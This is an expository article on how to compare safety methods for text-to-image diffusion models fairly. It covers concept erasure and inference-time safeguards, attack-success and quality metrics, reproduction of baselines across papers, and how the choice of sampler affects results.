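# Fair comparison of safety methods for text-to-image models

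## How safety methods for text-to-image models are tested

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many widely used open models, such as the Stable Diffusion series, are diffusion models that learn from very large collections of captioned images from the web. Those collections include nudity, violence and hateful imagery, which the models can reproduce, sometimes even when the prompt does not mention it. A safety method is any change to a text-to-image system meant to stop it from producing a class of unwanted images.

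Filtering unsafe images out of the training data takes a lot of computation and does not fully prevent unsafe output. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran 4,703 test prompts through Stable Diffusion v1.4, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the images. Version 2.0, retrained on filtered data for 150,000 GPU-hours, still produced 417 such images. Most researchers therefore start from a finished model, called the base model, and add a safety method to it. They rank the methods by how often unsafe images still appear and how much image quality declines. Both measures also depend on choices unrelated to the method, and researchers have not agreed on those choices. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) describe the evaluation protocols as fragmented in *EMMA*, a benchmark for methods that remove concepts from models.

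### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model makes a picture by gradually removing noise from an array of random numbers. The model receives the array and the prompt, and predicts which part of the array is noise. A fixed rule subtracts some of the predicted noise, and the model then makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner array. The process removes a little noise at a time because predicting all of it at once is extremely hard, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022). In Stable Diffusion, the array is a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder network expands into pixels at the end.

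Anyone who runs the model has to choose several settings. The sampler, which software libraries often call the scheduler, is the rule that turns the model's successive predictions into an image. The number of inference steps is the number of times the sampler updates the image as it turns noise into a picture. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, used 28 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 50 for FLUX Dev, and 4 for models trained to generate images in few steps. The seed determines the random starting noise and any noise the sampler adds later. Two runs with the same seed start from the same noise, so their images can be compared directly.

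The guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt steers generation. In the usual technique, classifier-free guidance, the model makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt $c$ and one without it, and the sampler receives

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy array at step $t$ and $s$ is the guidance scale. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes. At $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's influence. If, for one entry of the array, the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

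Not all papers write the guidance scale the same way. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) writes the guided prediction as $(1+\omega)\,\epsilon(z_t,c) - \omega\,\epsilon(z_t)$, which is the same formula with $s = 1 + \omega$. A scale of $s = 7.5$ is therefore $\omega = 6.5$, so copying a number from one notation to the other changes the strength of guidance, possibly without anyone noticing.

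### Three families of safety method

**Fine-tuned erasure** trains the base model further until it no longer produces a chosen concept. The standard example is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues. A frozen copy of the base model makes two predictions for a partly denoised image, one with the name of the concept and one without. The model under training then learns to output, whenever it receives the concept's name,

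$$\epsilon^*(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t)]$$

where the star marks the frozen copy and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with a negative scale: the concept's name now pushes the picture away from the concept. Training takes 1,000 updates and needs no images from outside. ESD comes in two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the image network, and suits artistic styles that a prompt has to name. ESD-u changes the other layers, and worked best for nudity, which often appears without any mention in the prompt.

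**Closed-form weight editing** also changes the weights, but computes the new ones directly. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced, edits the matrices that carry the prompt's text into the cross-attention layers. For each such matrix it finds the $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

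Here $E$ is the set of concepts to edit, $P$ is the set to preserve, and each $c$ is a vector representing a concept's text. Minimizing the first sum moves the output for each edited concept toward a new target $v_i^*$. To moderate nudity, the target is the output that an empty prompt would give. The second sum keeps the outputs for preserved concepts close to their original values. This least-squares problem has an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute. Some methods combine the two approaches. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE trains a small adapter for each concept and then fuses the adapters in closed form.

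**Training-free safeguards** leave the weights alone and act while the image is being generated. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third prediction at each step, conditioned on a text that lists twenty kinds of unwanted content. It then subtracts a safety term from the guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma]$$

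The term $\gamma$ points from the prediction made without a prompt toward the prediction for unsafe concepts, so subtracting it steers the image away from those concepts. It applies only to the parts of the array where the prompt would otherwise lead toward unsafe concepts. It also starts only after a warm-up period, which leaves the overall composition mostly intact.

SAFREE works mainly on the prompt's embedding, the list of vectors that represents the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words). A few unsafe keywords span a subspace of the embedding space. SAFREE leaves out each token in turn and measures how far the rest of the prompt lies from that subspace. If the distance is more than 1 percent above the average for the other tokens, SAFREE treats the token as unsafe and replaces its vector with a projection that removes the unsafe component. It uses the filtered embedding for only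 some of the generation steps, and the number of steps depends on how much the projection changed the prompt. Another kind of training-free safeguard steers away from example images instead of words.

Papers classify these methods differently. Yoon and colleagues count closed-form editing such as UCE as training-free, while Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, group UCE with ESD under model editing. A claim to be the best training-free method can therefore refer to different sets of methods in different papers. For planning a comparison, it is useful to distinguish methods that change the model's weights from methods that do not. A weight edit is finished before the first test image is generated, whereas a safeguard such as SLD acts inside the sampling loop, so changing the sampler or step count also changes what the safeguard does.

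### One evaluation from start to finish

A typical test has an unsafe half and a harmless half. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the DDPM sampler and 50 inference steps. The unsafe half used three published sets of adversarial prompts, built by other researchers to get past safeguards: Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts), UnlearnDiff (116) and MMA-Diffusion (1,000). The researchers generated images with the base model alone and with each safety method, then ran every image through NudeNet, a detector that returns a probability of nudity.

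Two summary numbers come out of those probabilities. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images that the detector scores as unsafe above a set threshold, here 0.6. The toxic rate (TR) is the detector's average unsafe probability over all test images. For $N$ images with probabilities $p_i$ and a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of images with } p_i > \tau}{N}, \qquad \text{TR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

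For content beyond nudity, Kim and colleagues report an inappropriate probability (IP), which is the probability that an image is inappropriate according to another detector, Q16. They average it over prompts in seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. An average can hide a few prompts on which a safety method fails badly. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) therefore reports the expected maximum over 25 prompts alongside the probability of inappropriate content.

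The harmless prompts test how a safety method affects ordinary pictures. Kim and colleagues generated 10,000 images from captions in COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, and computed two scores. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much the feature statistics of the generated images differ from those of reference images, in this case 10,000 COCO photographs. Lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a pair of neural networks that map pictures and texts into one space, and the score is the cosine similarity between image and caption in that space. Higher is better. Some papers multiply the CLIP score by 100, so for the same base model Kim and colleagues report 31.38 and Park and colleagues report 0.312.

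Part of the result, with the safety columns for Ring-A-Bell only, looks like this:

| Method | ASR | TR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion v1.4) | 0.797 | 0.809 | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| ESD | 0.456 | 0.506 | 27.38 | 30.59 |
| SLD | 0.481 | 0.573 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.311 | 25.29 | 30.98 |

ESD and SLD have similar ASR, but SLD worsens FID far more. SAFREE does better on all four scores. The test leaves out a lot, though. Wei and colleagues also measure whether a model can still draw things that resemble the erased concept, how long erasure and generation take, and whether the method shifts the gender and ethnicity of the people in the pictures.

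### When ASR and TR disagree

In the table above, ASR and TR put the methods in the same order. They need not. Suppose two methods each produce four images, and the detector returns these probabilities:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | ASR (threshold 0.6) | TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

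Method B has the better ASR because only one of its images crosses the threshold. Method A has the better TR because two of its images are almost certainly clean, while three of B's are just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises B's ASR to 1.00 but leaves A's at 0.50.

Such disagreements appear in published results. On UnlearnDiff prompts, Park and colleagues found that UCE had the better ASR (0.265, against 0.284 for SAFREE), but SAFREE had the better TR (0.345, against 0.354 for UCE). When they added SLD to the newer model SDXL, ASR rose from 0.696 to 0.709 while TR fell from 0.717 to 0.683. On a set of 79 prompts, that rise in ASR would be a single image. If a paper reported only one of the two metrics, SLD could appear to have helped or to have done harm, depending on the metric.

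### Two questions and the unmodified model run

People compare safety methods for two purposes, and each requires different things to be equal. A researcher usually wants to know which mechanism works better under equal conditions. A company choosing what to deploy wants to know which complete system is safer with the base model, sampler and settings it ships with.

| Setting | Which mechanism works better? | Which system is safer as shipped? |
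|---|---|---|
| Base model | Equal | Each system's own |
| Sampler, inference steps, guidance scale | Equal | As released |
| Seeds | Equal | Equal number of images per prompt; same seeds where possible |
| Unsafe keywords or example images | Equal where the methods accept the same kind | As released |
| Test prompts, detector, threshold | Equal | Equal |
| Captions and reference images for quality | Equal | Equal |
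| Unmodified model run | One, shared by all methods | One for each system, at its own settings |

Park and colleagues follow the middle column in their main comparison on Stable Diffusion v1.4, where every method uses the same sampler, seeds and 50 steps. For newer base models, they switch to each model's native sampling settings. Safeguards remain comparable within each of those models, but a gap between two models reflects all the differences between them. Readers go wrong when they take a result that answers one question as an answer to the other.

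The last row of the table, the unmodified model run, matters for both purposes. It tests the base model without any safety method, under the same settings, and provides the baseline for judging an ASR. Kim and colleagues tested SAFREE with the Ring-A-Bell prompts on two base models and got an ASR of 0.278 on both, which is 22 unsafe images out of 79. Without SAFREE, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced 63 unsafe images and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 produced only 24. The two combinations look equally safe on this test to someone choosing a system, but they give very different evidence about the mechanism, because SAFREE lowered the count by 41 on v1.4 and by 2 on Stable Diffusion 3.

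Quality scores also need to be compared with those of the unmodified model. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues report an FID of 14.49 for the original Stable Diffusion, against 25.04 in the evaluation above, so FIDs from the two papers are not directly comparable. Within the UCE paper, FID rose from 14.49 to 15.09 after the erasure of 100 artists' styles and to 72.40 after the erasure of 500.

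Testing the unmodified model also helps explain why two papers disagree. For Stable Diffusion v1.4 on Ring-A-Bell, Kim and colleagues and Park and colleagues report the same ASR for the unmodified model (0.797), ESD (0.456) and SAFREE (0.278). For SLD, Kim and colleagues report 0.481 and Park and colleagues report 0.646. Since the other three figures match, the prompts, detector and base model are unlikely causes of the difference. The most likely cause is how each group ran SLD. SLD has four proposed configurations of increasing strength, so the name alone does not identify what a group tested.

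## Running each baseline by its official procedure

A baseline is an existing safety method against which researchers compare a new one. Its official procedure is the code, settings, instructions and any checkpoint (a saved file of model weights) that its authors released. The two SLD scores at the end of the previous section, 0.481 and 0.646, differ even though the groups that reported them used the same base model, sampler and number of steps.

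### Four ways to obtain a baseline's score

The easiest way to get a baseline's score is to copy it from an earlier paper. A copied score is valid only if the earlier test used the same base model, prompts, detector, threshold and sampling settings, and any mistake in it carries over. Arithmetic can reveal some mismatches. With one image per prompt, the ASR multiplied by the number of prompts must be a whole number, apart from rounding.

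This check reveals a likely inconsistency in the SAFREE paper's Ring-A-Bell results. The selection of prompts that Kim and colleagues trace to the SAFREE code repository has 79 prompts. Yoon and colleagues report an ASR of 0.114 for SAFREE, which is 9 images out of 79. Their score of 0.831 for the unmodified model does not fit 79 prompts, since 65 images give 0.823 and 66 give 0.835. Their scores for ESD (0.528), UCE (0.331) and RECE (0.134), another closed-form weight edit, do not fit either. All four scores fit a set of 142 prompts, at 118, 75, 47 and 19 images. The results most likely mix scores from two versions of the prompt set, perhaps because some scores came from an earlier paper. If so, they are weak evidence that SAFREE beats RECE.

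Running the released checkpoint leaves less room for error because the method's developers trained the weights themselves. But a checkpoint exists only for the base model and concept they chose, and its training data may overlap with the test data. Park and colleagues tested nine safeguards on ViSU, a collection of prompts that covers 20 kinds of harm. Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to remove unsafe concepts, had the lowest average unsafe rate, 0.090, but they point out that its developers had fine-tuned it on ViSU's training portion. On Ring-A-Bell, Safe-CLIP had an ASR of 0.582, worse than those of ESD, UCE and SAFREE.

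If no suitable checkpoint exists, a researcher can retrain the method with the official code, but a training recipe for one base model may fail on another. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) reports that one fine-tuning recipe severely degraded images on FLUX.1-lite-8B, and that reducing the adapter's strength did not restore them. A comparison that included such a run would count a failed transfer as a weakness of the method.

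The last option is to reimplement the method, which is often necessary when the official code does not support a newer base model. Park and colleagues wrote their own versions of SLD and SAFREE for four newer models. Yoon and colleagues had published SAFREE results for one of these models, SDXL, so the two versions can be compared. On Ring-A-Bell, Yoon and colleagues' version cut the number of unsafe images from 42 to 19, and Park and colleagues' version cut it from 55 to 24. The starting counts differ, but both versions removed a little over half of the unsafe images, which suggests that the reimplementation is sound. On FLUX.1, Park and colleagues' version removed only one of 58 unsafe images. There is no official result for that model, so a reader cannot tell whether SAFREE itself works badly on FLUX.1 or the reimplementation is faulty.

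### What to record about each run

A method's name rarely identifies what a group ran. SLD, with its four configurations, is the clearest case. Schramowski and colleagues tested each one on I2P, their set of 4,703 prompts from real users, and measured image quality on COCO captions:

| SLD configuration | Warm-up steps | Safety guidance scale | Threshold | Share of inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
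| None (unmodified model) | – | – | – | 0.39 | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0.29 | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.13 | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 18.76 |

A shorter warm-up lets the safety term act sooner, and a higher threshold lets it change more of the image. The weak configuration leaves about three times as many inappropriate images as the max configuration, so the meaning of "better than SLD" depends heavily on which configuration was tested. The max configuration lies outside the ranges that Schramowski and colleagues recommend, which are 5 to 20 warm-up steps, a scale of 100 to 3,000 and a threshold of at most 0.03. They offer it for sensitive uses, such as systems for children, and warn that it probably conflicts with their aim of changing images as little as possible.

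ESD has the same problem on a smaller scale. A nudity test that used ESD-x, the variant for artistic styles, would understate the method's effectiveness. Kim and colleagues and Park and colleagues write only "ESD" in their results tables, without specifying the variant.

The target concept matters as much as the variant. Kim and colleagues note that SLD's text describes harmful content in general, while SAFREE's keywords in a nudity test cover only nudity. A nudity test run with these defaults therefore compares a general safeguard with a specialized one. In Park and colleagues' ViSU test, both methods used the same seven categories of harm, and SLD had a slightly lower unsafe rate than SAFREE (0.180 against 0.205, or 5 images in 200), whereas SAFREE did far better in the nudity tests.

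Some methods also depend on an outside component. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces STG, a safeguard that guides generation with a safety function, a program that scores how safe the expected final image is. The version of this guidance that acts directly on the partly denoised image assumes that the score is proportional to the true probability that the image is safe. Two functions could rank every image identically and still steer generation differently, because their scores rise at different rates. Anyone who runs such a method has to name the function as well as the code.

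CALM, the safeguard that Park and colleagues propose, depends on a list that pairs unsafe terms with harmless alternatives. A language model writes the list, and they tested CALM with lists from three different models. On MMA-Diffusion, CALM's attack success rate (ASR) was 0.182 with the original list from ChatGPT, 0.122 with one from Gemini and 0.213 with one from Qwen3-8B. A later paper that uses CALM as a baseline could follow the same written description and report any of these scores.

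A complete record of a baseline run would therefore include:

- the code repository and the exact version of the code
- the checkpoint, or the training settings and seed if the researchers trained their own
- the named variant, and every setting that differs from the official default
- the target concept, in the exact words or keywords the method received
- any outside scoring model or generated list
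- how many settings the researchers tried, on which prompts, and how they chose among them

The record for a copied score should name the paper and its version. The February 2026 version of Kim and colleagues' paper, for instance, is the sixth.

### Official defaults or an equal tuning budget

Researchers usually know their own method better than the baselines, and they tune it until it works well. They then have to decide whether to tune the baselines the same way or run them with their official settings.

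Official defaults are easy for others to reproduce, and they match what most users of the released code will get. They also prevent researchers from picking weak settings for rival methods or tuning baselines to the test prompts. But *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* describes a case in which the defaults fail. Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), a safeguard from 2026 that steers generation away from unsafe example images, acts only in the first 20 percent of the sampling process. With four inference steps, none falls in that window, so the default would have tested the unmodified model. The researchers retuned SGF and STG before comparing them with their own method.

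Default settings can also make a comparison unfair even when they work. Schramowski and colleagues designed SLD to keep images close to the original, while a newer method may aim only to block as much as possible. Comparing the two at their defaults partly measures this difference in goals. To tune them equally, evaluators try the same number of settings for each method on a separate set of prompts and use the same rule to choose each method's best setting.

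*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) includes both careful and uneven tuning. In one comparison, the researchers searched over SLD's threshold and showed the version that performed best at high safety. For their Stable Diffusion examples, they chose their own method's settings separately for each prompt but set SLD to be as uninvasive as possible. They say this choice explains SLD's better image quality and relatively low safety in those examples.

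Equal tuning needs a rule that includes image quality. If the rule were "lowest ASR", every method would be run at its most aggressive setting. The choice of rule changes the result for SLD, which Yoon and colleagues ran in three configurations. The CLIP score was 31.3 for the unmodified model and 31.0, 29.6 and 28.5 for the medium, strong and max configurations. A rule that allows a loss of at most 0.5 points selects medium, which had an ASR of 0.646 on Ring-A-Bell. A rule without a quality limit selects max, which had an ASR of 0.570.

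"Equal" can also mean either an equal number of attempts or equal computing time, and the two differ because some methods take far longer to try than others. Yoon and colleagues measured about 4,500 seconds to train ESD and about 1 second to edit a model with UCE, plus 6.78 seconds per generated image for either. At those speeds, 20 attempts, each tested on 79 prompts, would take about 28 hours for ESD and 3 hours for UCE. Equal computing time would therefore allow many more attempts with UCE than with ESD.

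Someone choosing a system to deploy needs scores from the official defaults, or from the settings the system will actually use, while someone asking which mechanism works better needs scores from equally tuned methods. Reporting both takes little extra work once the tuning is done, and it shows how much of a new method's lead comes from the settings.

Tuning prompts should be separate from test prompts, whatever the tuning budget. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) introduces DSC, an add-on that sets how strongly SLD or SAFREE acts at each step. The researchers chose DSC's settings on prompts outside the test sets and kept them fixed across all tests. For SGF, the main competing method, they followed the released procedure, so SGF still did not get the tuning in their setup that DSC did.

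### The same baselines in three papers

Kim and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and *Decoupled Safety Control* all tested SLD, SAFREE and ESD on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the DDPM sampler and 50 steps. In each cell below, the first number is the ASR reported by both Kim and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control*, and the second is from Park and colleagues. In the two SGF rows, the first number comes only from *Decoupled Safety Control*.

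| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 / 0.797 | 0.809 / 0.802 | 0.962 / 0.962 |
| ESD | 0.456 / 0.456 | 0.422 / 0.336 | 0.628 / 0.627 |
| SLD | 0.481 / 0.646 | 0.629 / 0.690 | 0.881 / 0.936 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 / 0.278 | 0.353 / 0.284 | 0.601 / 0.603 |
| SLD + SGF | 0.228 / 0.165 | 0.353 / 0.207 | 0.297 / 0.425 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 0.051 / 0.076 | 0.164 / 0.259 | 0.423 / 0.581 |

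Beyond the results in this table, the first two papers print the same ASR, TR, FID and CLIP scores for the unmodified model, ESD, RECE, SLD and SAFREE, 40 numbers in all. This suggests that the scores were copied, because a fresh run usually leaves small differences. For example, Park and colleagues match Kim and colleagues' Ring-A-Bell ASR for ESD exactly, but their TR is 0.503 instead of 0.506.

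Copying is the obvious explanation, but it is not certain. *Decoupled Safety Control* (DSC) reports using Kim and colleagues' released prompts and code, and the same code with the same seeds can reproduce a result exactly. The DSC researchers also had SLD and SAFREE images from another test, which they asked people to judge. The paper does not say which baseline scores, if any, it copied.

Either way, the two papers do not count as two independent measurements, and they may share an error. Both give 0.809 as the unmodified model's ASR on UnlearnDiff. With 116 prompts, 93 unsafe images give 0.802 and 94 give 0.810, so one image per prompt cannot produce 0.809. The same number appears in the neighboring column as the model's TR on Ring-A-Bell, so someone may have entered it twice. Park and colleagues report 0.802, which matches 93 unsafe images. But their UnlearnDiff column also lists 0.265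 for UCE, which falls between the values for 30 images (0.259) and 31 (0.267), and the arithmetic does not show what caused either mismatch.

**Why the SLD scores differ.** The likeliest cause, as the previous section explained, is how each group ran SLD. None of the three papers names the configuration it used, but the scores offer a clue, because Yoon and colleagues tested three configurations separately:

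| SLD run | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | ASR, MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score change from the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (Yoon and colleagues) | 0.646 | 0.942 | −0.3 |
| Strong (Yoon and colleagues) | 0.620 | 0.920 | −1.7 |
| Max (Yoon and colleagues) | 0.570 | 0.837 | −2.8 |
| Unnamed (Park and colleagues) | 0.646 | 0.936 | −0.6 |
| Unnamed (Kim and colleagues) | 0.481 | 0.881 | −2.1 |

Park and colleagues' run looks like the medium configuration on all three measures. Kim and colleagues' run falls between strong and max on two, and on Ring-A-Bell it blocked more than max did. They probably used a stronger configuration than Park and colleagues, though no published configuration matches their scores. This would also explain why SLD reduces image quality so much in their results.

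The two papers that tested SGF on UnlearnDiff report opposite results on whether SAFREE + SGF or SLD + SGF is safer. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, SAFREE + SGF produced 19 unsafe images and SLD + SGF produced 41. In Park and colleagues' test, SAFREE + SGF produced 30 and SLD + SGF produced 24. The six-image difference in Park and colleagues' test could be chance, which a later section discusses, but the change between the two papers is much larger.

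The step count cannot explain the reversal, since both papers used 50 steps. A different SLD configuration cannot explain it by itself either. Park and colleagues seem to have used a weaker SLD, which should have made their SLD + SGF result worse, but it was better on this test. SAFREE + SGF also unexpectedly did worse in Park and colleagues' test than in the other paper, even though SAFREE alone did better (33 unsafe images against 41).

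The effect of SGF therefore differed between the two papers. Adding it to SAFREE removed 22 unsafe images in one paper and 3 in the other, while adding it to SLD removed 32 and 56, respectively. A difference in SGF's strength, the window of steps in which it acts or its set of unsafe example images could produce this pattern. Park and colleagues do not report their SGF settings.

The UnlearnDiff prompts may also have contributed. ESD and SAFREE each have nearly the same ASR in all three papers on the other two prompt sets, but on UnlearnDiff, ESD's results differ by 10 images and SAFREE's by 8. Park and colleagues used a seed of 42 unless a dataset specified its own. If the other groups handled dataset-specified seeds differently, the results could diverge on one prompt set and agree on the rest. This is a guess, because the published descriptions do not establish the cause of the reversal.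 The next step would be to compare the configuration files. Park and colleagues and Kim and colleagues have public code, but *Decoupled Safety Control* came without a code release.

Despite this uncertainty, the new methods' lead over SGF holds on MMA-Diffusion. DSC added to SAFREE had an ASR of 0.167 there and CALM had 0.182, both far below either paper's SGF results. On Ring-A-Bell, CALM and SAFREE + SGF tied at 0.076 in Park and colleagues' test, but CALM would have ranked behind if SAFREE + SGF had scored 0.051, as it did in the other paper.

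### Rankings that change when someone else runs the methods

Testing many methods in one pipeline, with the same prompts and detector for all, removes much of this confusion. It does not settle how strongly each baseline should act. Yoon and colleagues compared SAFREE with eight other methods, and later groups put some of the same methods through their own pipelines. Each cell gives the ASR on Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion, in that order:

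| Method | Yoon and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.331, 0.430, 0.867 | – | 0.114, 0.265, 0.414 |
| RECE | 0.134, 0.655, 0.675 | 0.177, 0.284, 0.651 | – |
| SAFREE | 0.114, 0.282, 0.585 | 0.278, 0.353, 0.601 | 0.278, 0.284, 0.603 |

SAFREE beats UCE and RECE on all three prompt sets in the paper that introduced it. But UCE beats SAFREE on all three in Park and colleagues' test, and RECE beats SAFREE on two of the three in Kim and colleagues' test. SAFREE's count of unsafe images on Ring-A-Bell rose from 9 to 22 when other groups ran it.

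Differences in the prompt sets explain part of this. Yoon and colleagues' UnlearnDiff scores are also consistent with a set of 142 prompts, while Kim and colleagues used 116 after removing prompts about self-harm and other subjects. The sampling settings may also differ. Kim and colleagues state that the official SAFREE code uses 50 steps, but Yoon and colleagues timed the methods at 100 steps. The official procedure can be ambiguous when a paper and its code give different numbers.

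The quality scores suggest another cause. Yoon and colleagues found that UCE left the CLIP score on COCO captions unchanged at 31.3, while Park and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 0.312 to 0.303, or 0.9 points on the same scale. RECE lowered the score by 0.4 points in Yoon and colleagues' test and by 1.1 in Kim and colleagues' test. In Yoon and colleagues' runs, where both methods reduced quality less, UCE also blocked less on all three prompt sets. RECE blocked less on UnlearnDiff and slightly less on MMA-Diffusion, but more on Ring-A-Bell. A milder setting or a narrower list of concepts to erase would explain most of this pattern, but not RECE's Ring-A-Bell score.

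ESD followed a similar pattern. On UnlearnDiff, Yoon and colleagues report an ASR of 0.761 for ESD and 0.697 for the unmodified model, so the safety method appears to have made the model less safe. Kim and colleagues found that ESD lowered ASR from 0.809 to 0.422. Use of the wrong ESD variant does not explain this gap, unless Yoon and colleagues took their safety scores from a different model than the one whose weights they measured. They report that ESD changed 94.65 percent of the model's weights, which fits ESD-u, since ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers.

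A result is worth rechecking before publication if a baseline scores worse than the unmodified model or an add-on weakens the method it is supposed to improve. Park and colleagues tested CASG, which picks the most relevant category of harm for each prompt, on top of SAFREE. Adding CASG raised the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 0.278 to 0.722. CASG may interfere with SAFREE, or the combination may have replaced SAFREE's nudity keywords with terms for another category, in which case the two runs had different targets. Rerunning the combination with the category fixed to nudity would distinguish these explanations.

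Wei and colleagues describe evaluation protocols as fragmented, and this applies to the baselines too. As a safeguard, researchers can reproduce one published result for each baseline, using the original prompts and settings, before moving it into the shared pipeline. If they cannot reproduce the published score, the problem lies in the run or in the original paper, and they can look for it before it affects a ranking.

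### Methods left out for want of a checkpoint

Following official procedures strictly can also reduce the number of methods compared. For content beyond nudity, Kim and colleagues used 10,000 prompts from CoPro, a dataset that covers seven kinds of unsafe content. They left out ESD, RECE and all other training-based methods because no official checkpoints existed for the task, so the only baselines were SLD and SAFREE. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports the same test with the same two baselines.

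The omission avoids blaming a method for someone else's poor training run. It also means the results can support a claim to be the safest of the training-free safeguards tested, but not the safest method on CoPro. Park and colleagues' test on all 20 ViSU categories suggests that the missing methods could have affected the comparison. MACE, which changes the model's weights, had an average unsafe rate of 0.170, slightly better than SLD (0.180) and SAFREE (0.205). UCE and ESD did worse, at 0.250 and 0.255. With only 200 images per method, the order of the first three is uncertain, but MACE was clearly competitive.

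Compute time is a weak reason to omit the fastest methods. A UCE edit takes seconds and needs only a list of concepts, so a researcher could make a seven-category version with the official code and label it as their own run. ESD takes over an hour to train, and the ESD paper tested it on narrower concepts, so the researcher also has to decide how to describe seven kinds of harm to it. If they don't train it, a table row marked "no official checkpoint" shows that the method is untested. Without that row, readers may assume that the new method has beaten it.

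## Matching the sampler, the number of steps and the seeds

Even if researchers run every baseline by its official procedure, the comparison can be unfair because the methods may use different samplers or numbers of steps. These settings affect every image, including those from the unmodified model. A difference in step count alone can change the share of unsafe images by more than half the gap between two published methods.

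### How DDPM, DDIM and Euler sampling differ

DDPM (short for denoising diffusion probabilistic model) and DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) are two common samplers for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Both use the model's noise prediction $\epsilon$ to estimate the finished image $\hat x_0$, then mix some noise back in to get an array slightly cleaner than the last one. One pair of formulas covers both:

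$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-b_t^2}\;\epsilon + b_t z$$

The number $\alpha_t$ is near 0 when the array is almost pure noise and near 1 when the image is almost clean. The array $z$ holds fresh random numbers, and $b_t$ sets how much of it the sampler adds. DDIM in its usual form has $b_t = 0$. Wizadwongsa, Chinchuthakun and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Sampling with Momentum for Mitigating Divergence Artifacts*, describe this form as deterministic after a random start. DDPM adds new noise at each step, with

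$$b_t^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}\left(1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}\right)$$

Suppose one entry of the array is 1.0, the model predicts noise of 0.6, and $\alpha$ goes from 0.64 to 0.81 in this step. The estimated clean value is then 0.8. DDIM always moves the entry to 0.98. DDPM moves it to 0.89 plus 0.33 times a random number, so a draw of 1 gives 1.22 and a draw of −1 gives 0.56.

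Euler sampling is a general way to follow a differential equation in short straight steps. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX predict a velocity $v$, which is the direction from the clean image toward the noise. The sampler moves the array against that direction as the noise level $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + (\sigma_{\text{next}} - \sigma)\,v$$

The plain Euler sampler, like the usual DDIM, adds no fresh noise. Dividing the DDIM formula by $\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}$ turns it into an Euler step on a rescaled array, so the two samplers give the same image on the same model if they use the same noise levels. However, software libraries often space the levels differently. The similarly named "Euler ancestral" sampler adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM has an optional setting that does the same.

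Samplers can differ in accuracy at the same number of steps. Wizadwongsa and colleagues analyze this with the test equation $x' = \lambda x$, for which each Euler step of length $\delta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 + \delta\lambda$. With $\lambda = -1$, steps of length 0.5 halve $x$ each time, so it approaches zero, but steps of length 2.5 multiply it by −1.5, so its magnitude grows without limit. Using fewer steps makes each step longer, which brings a sampler closer to this failure.

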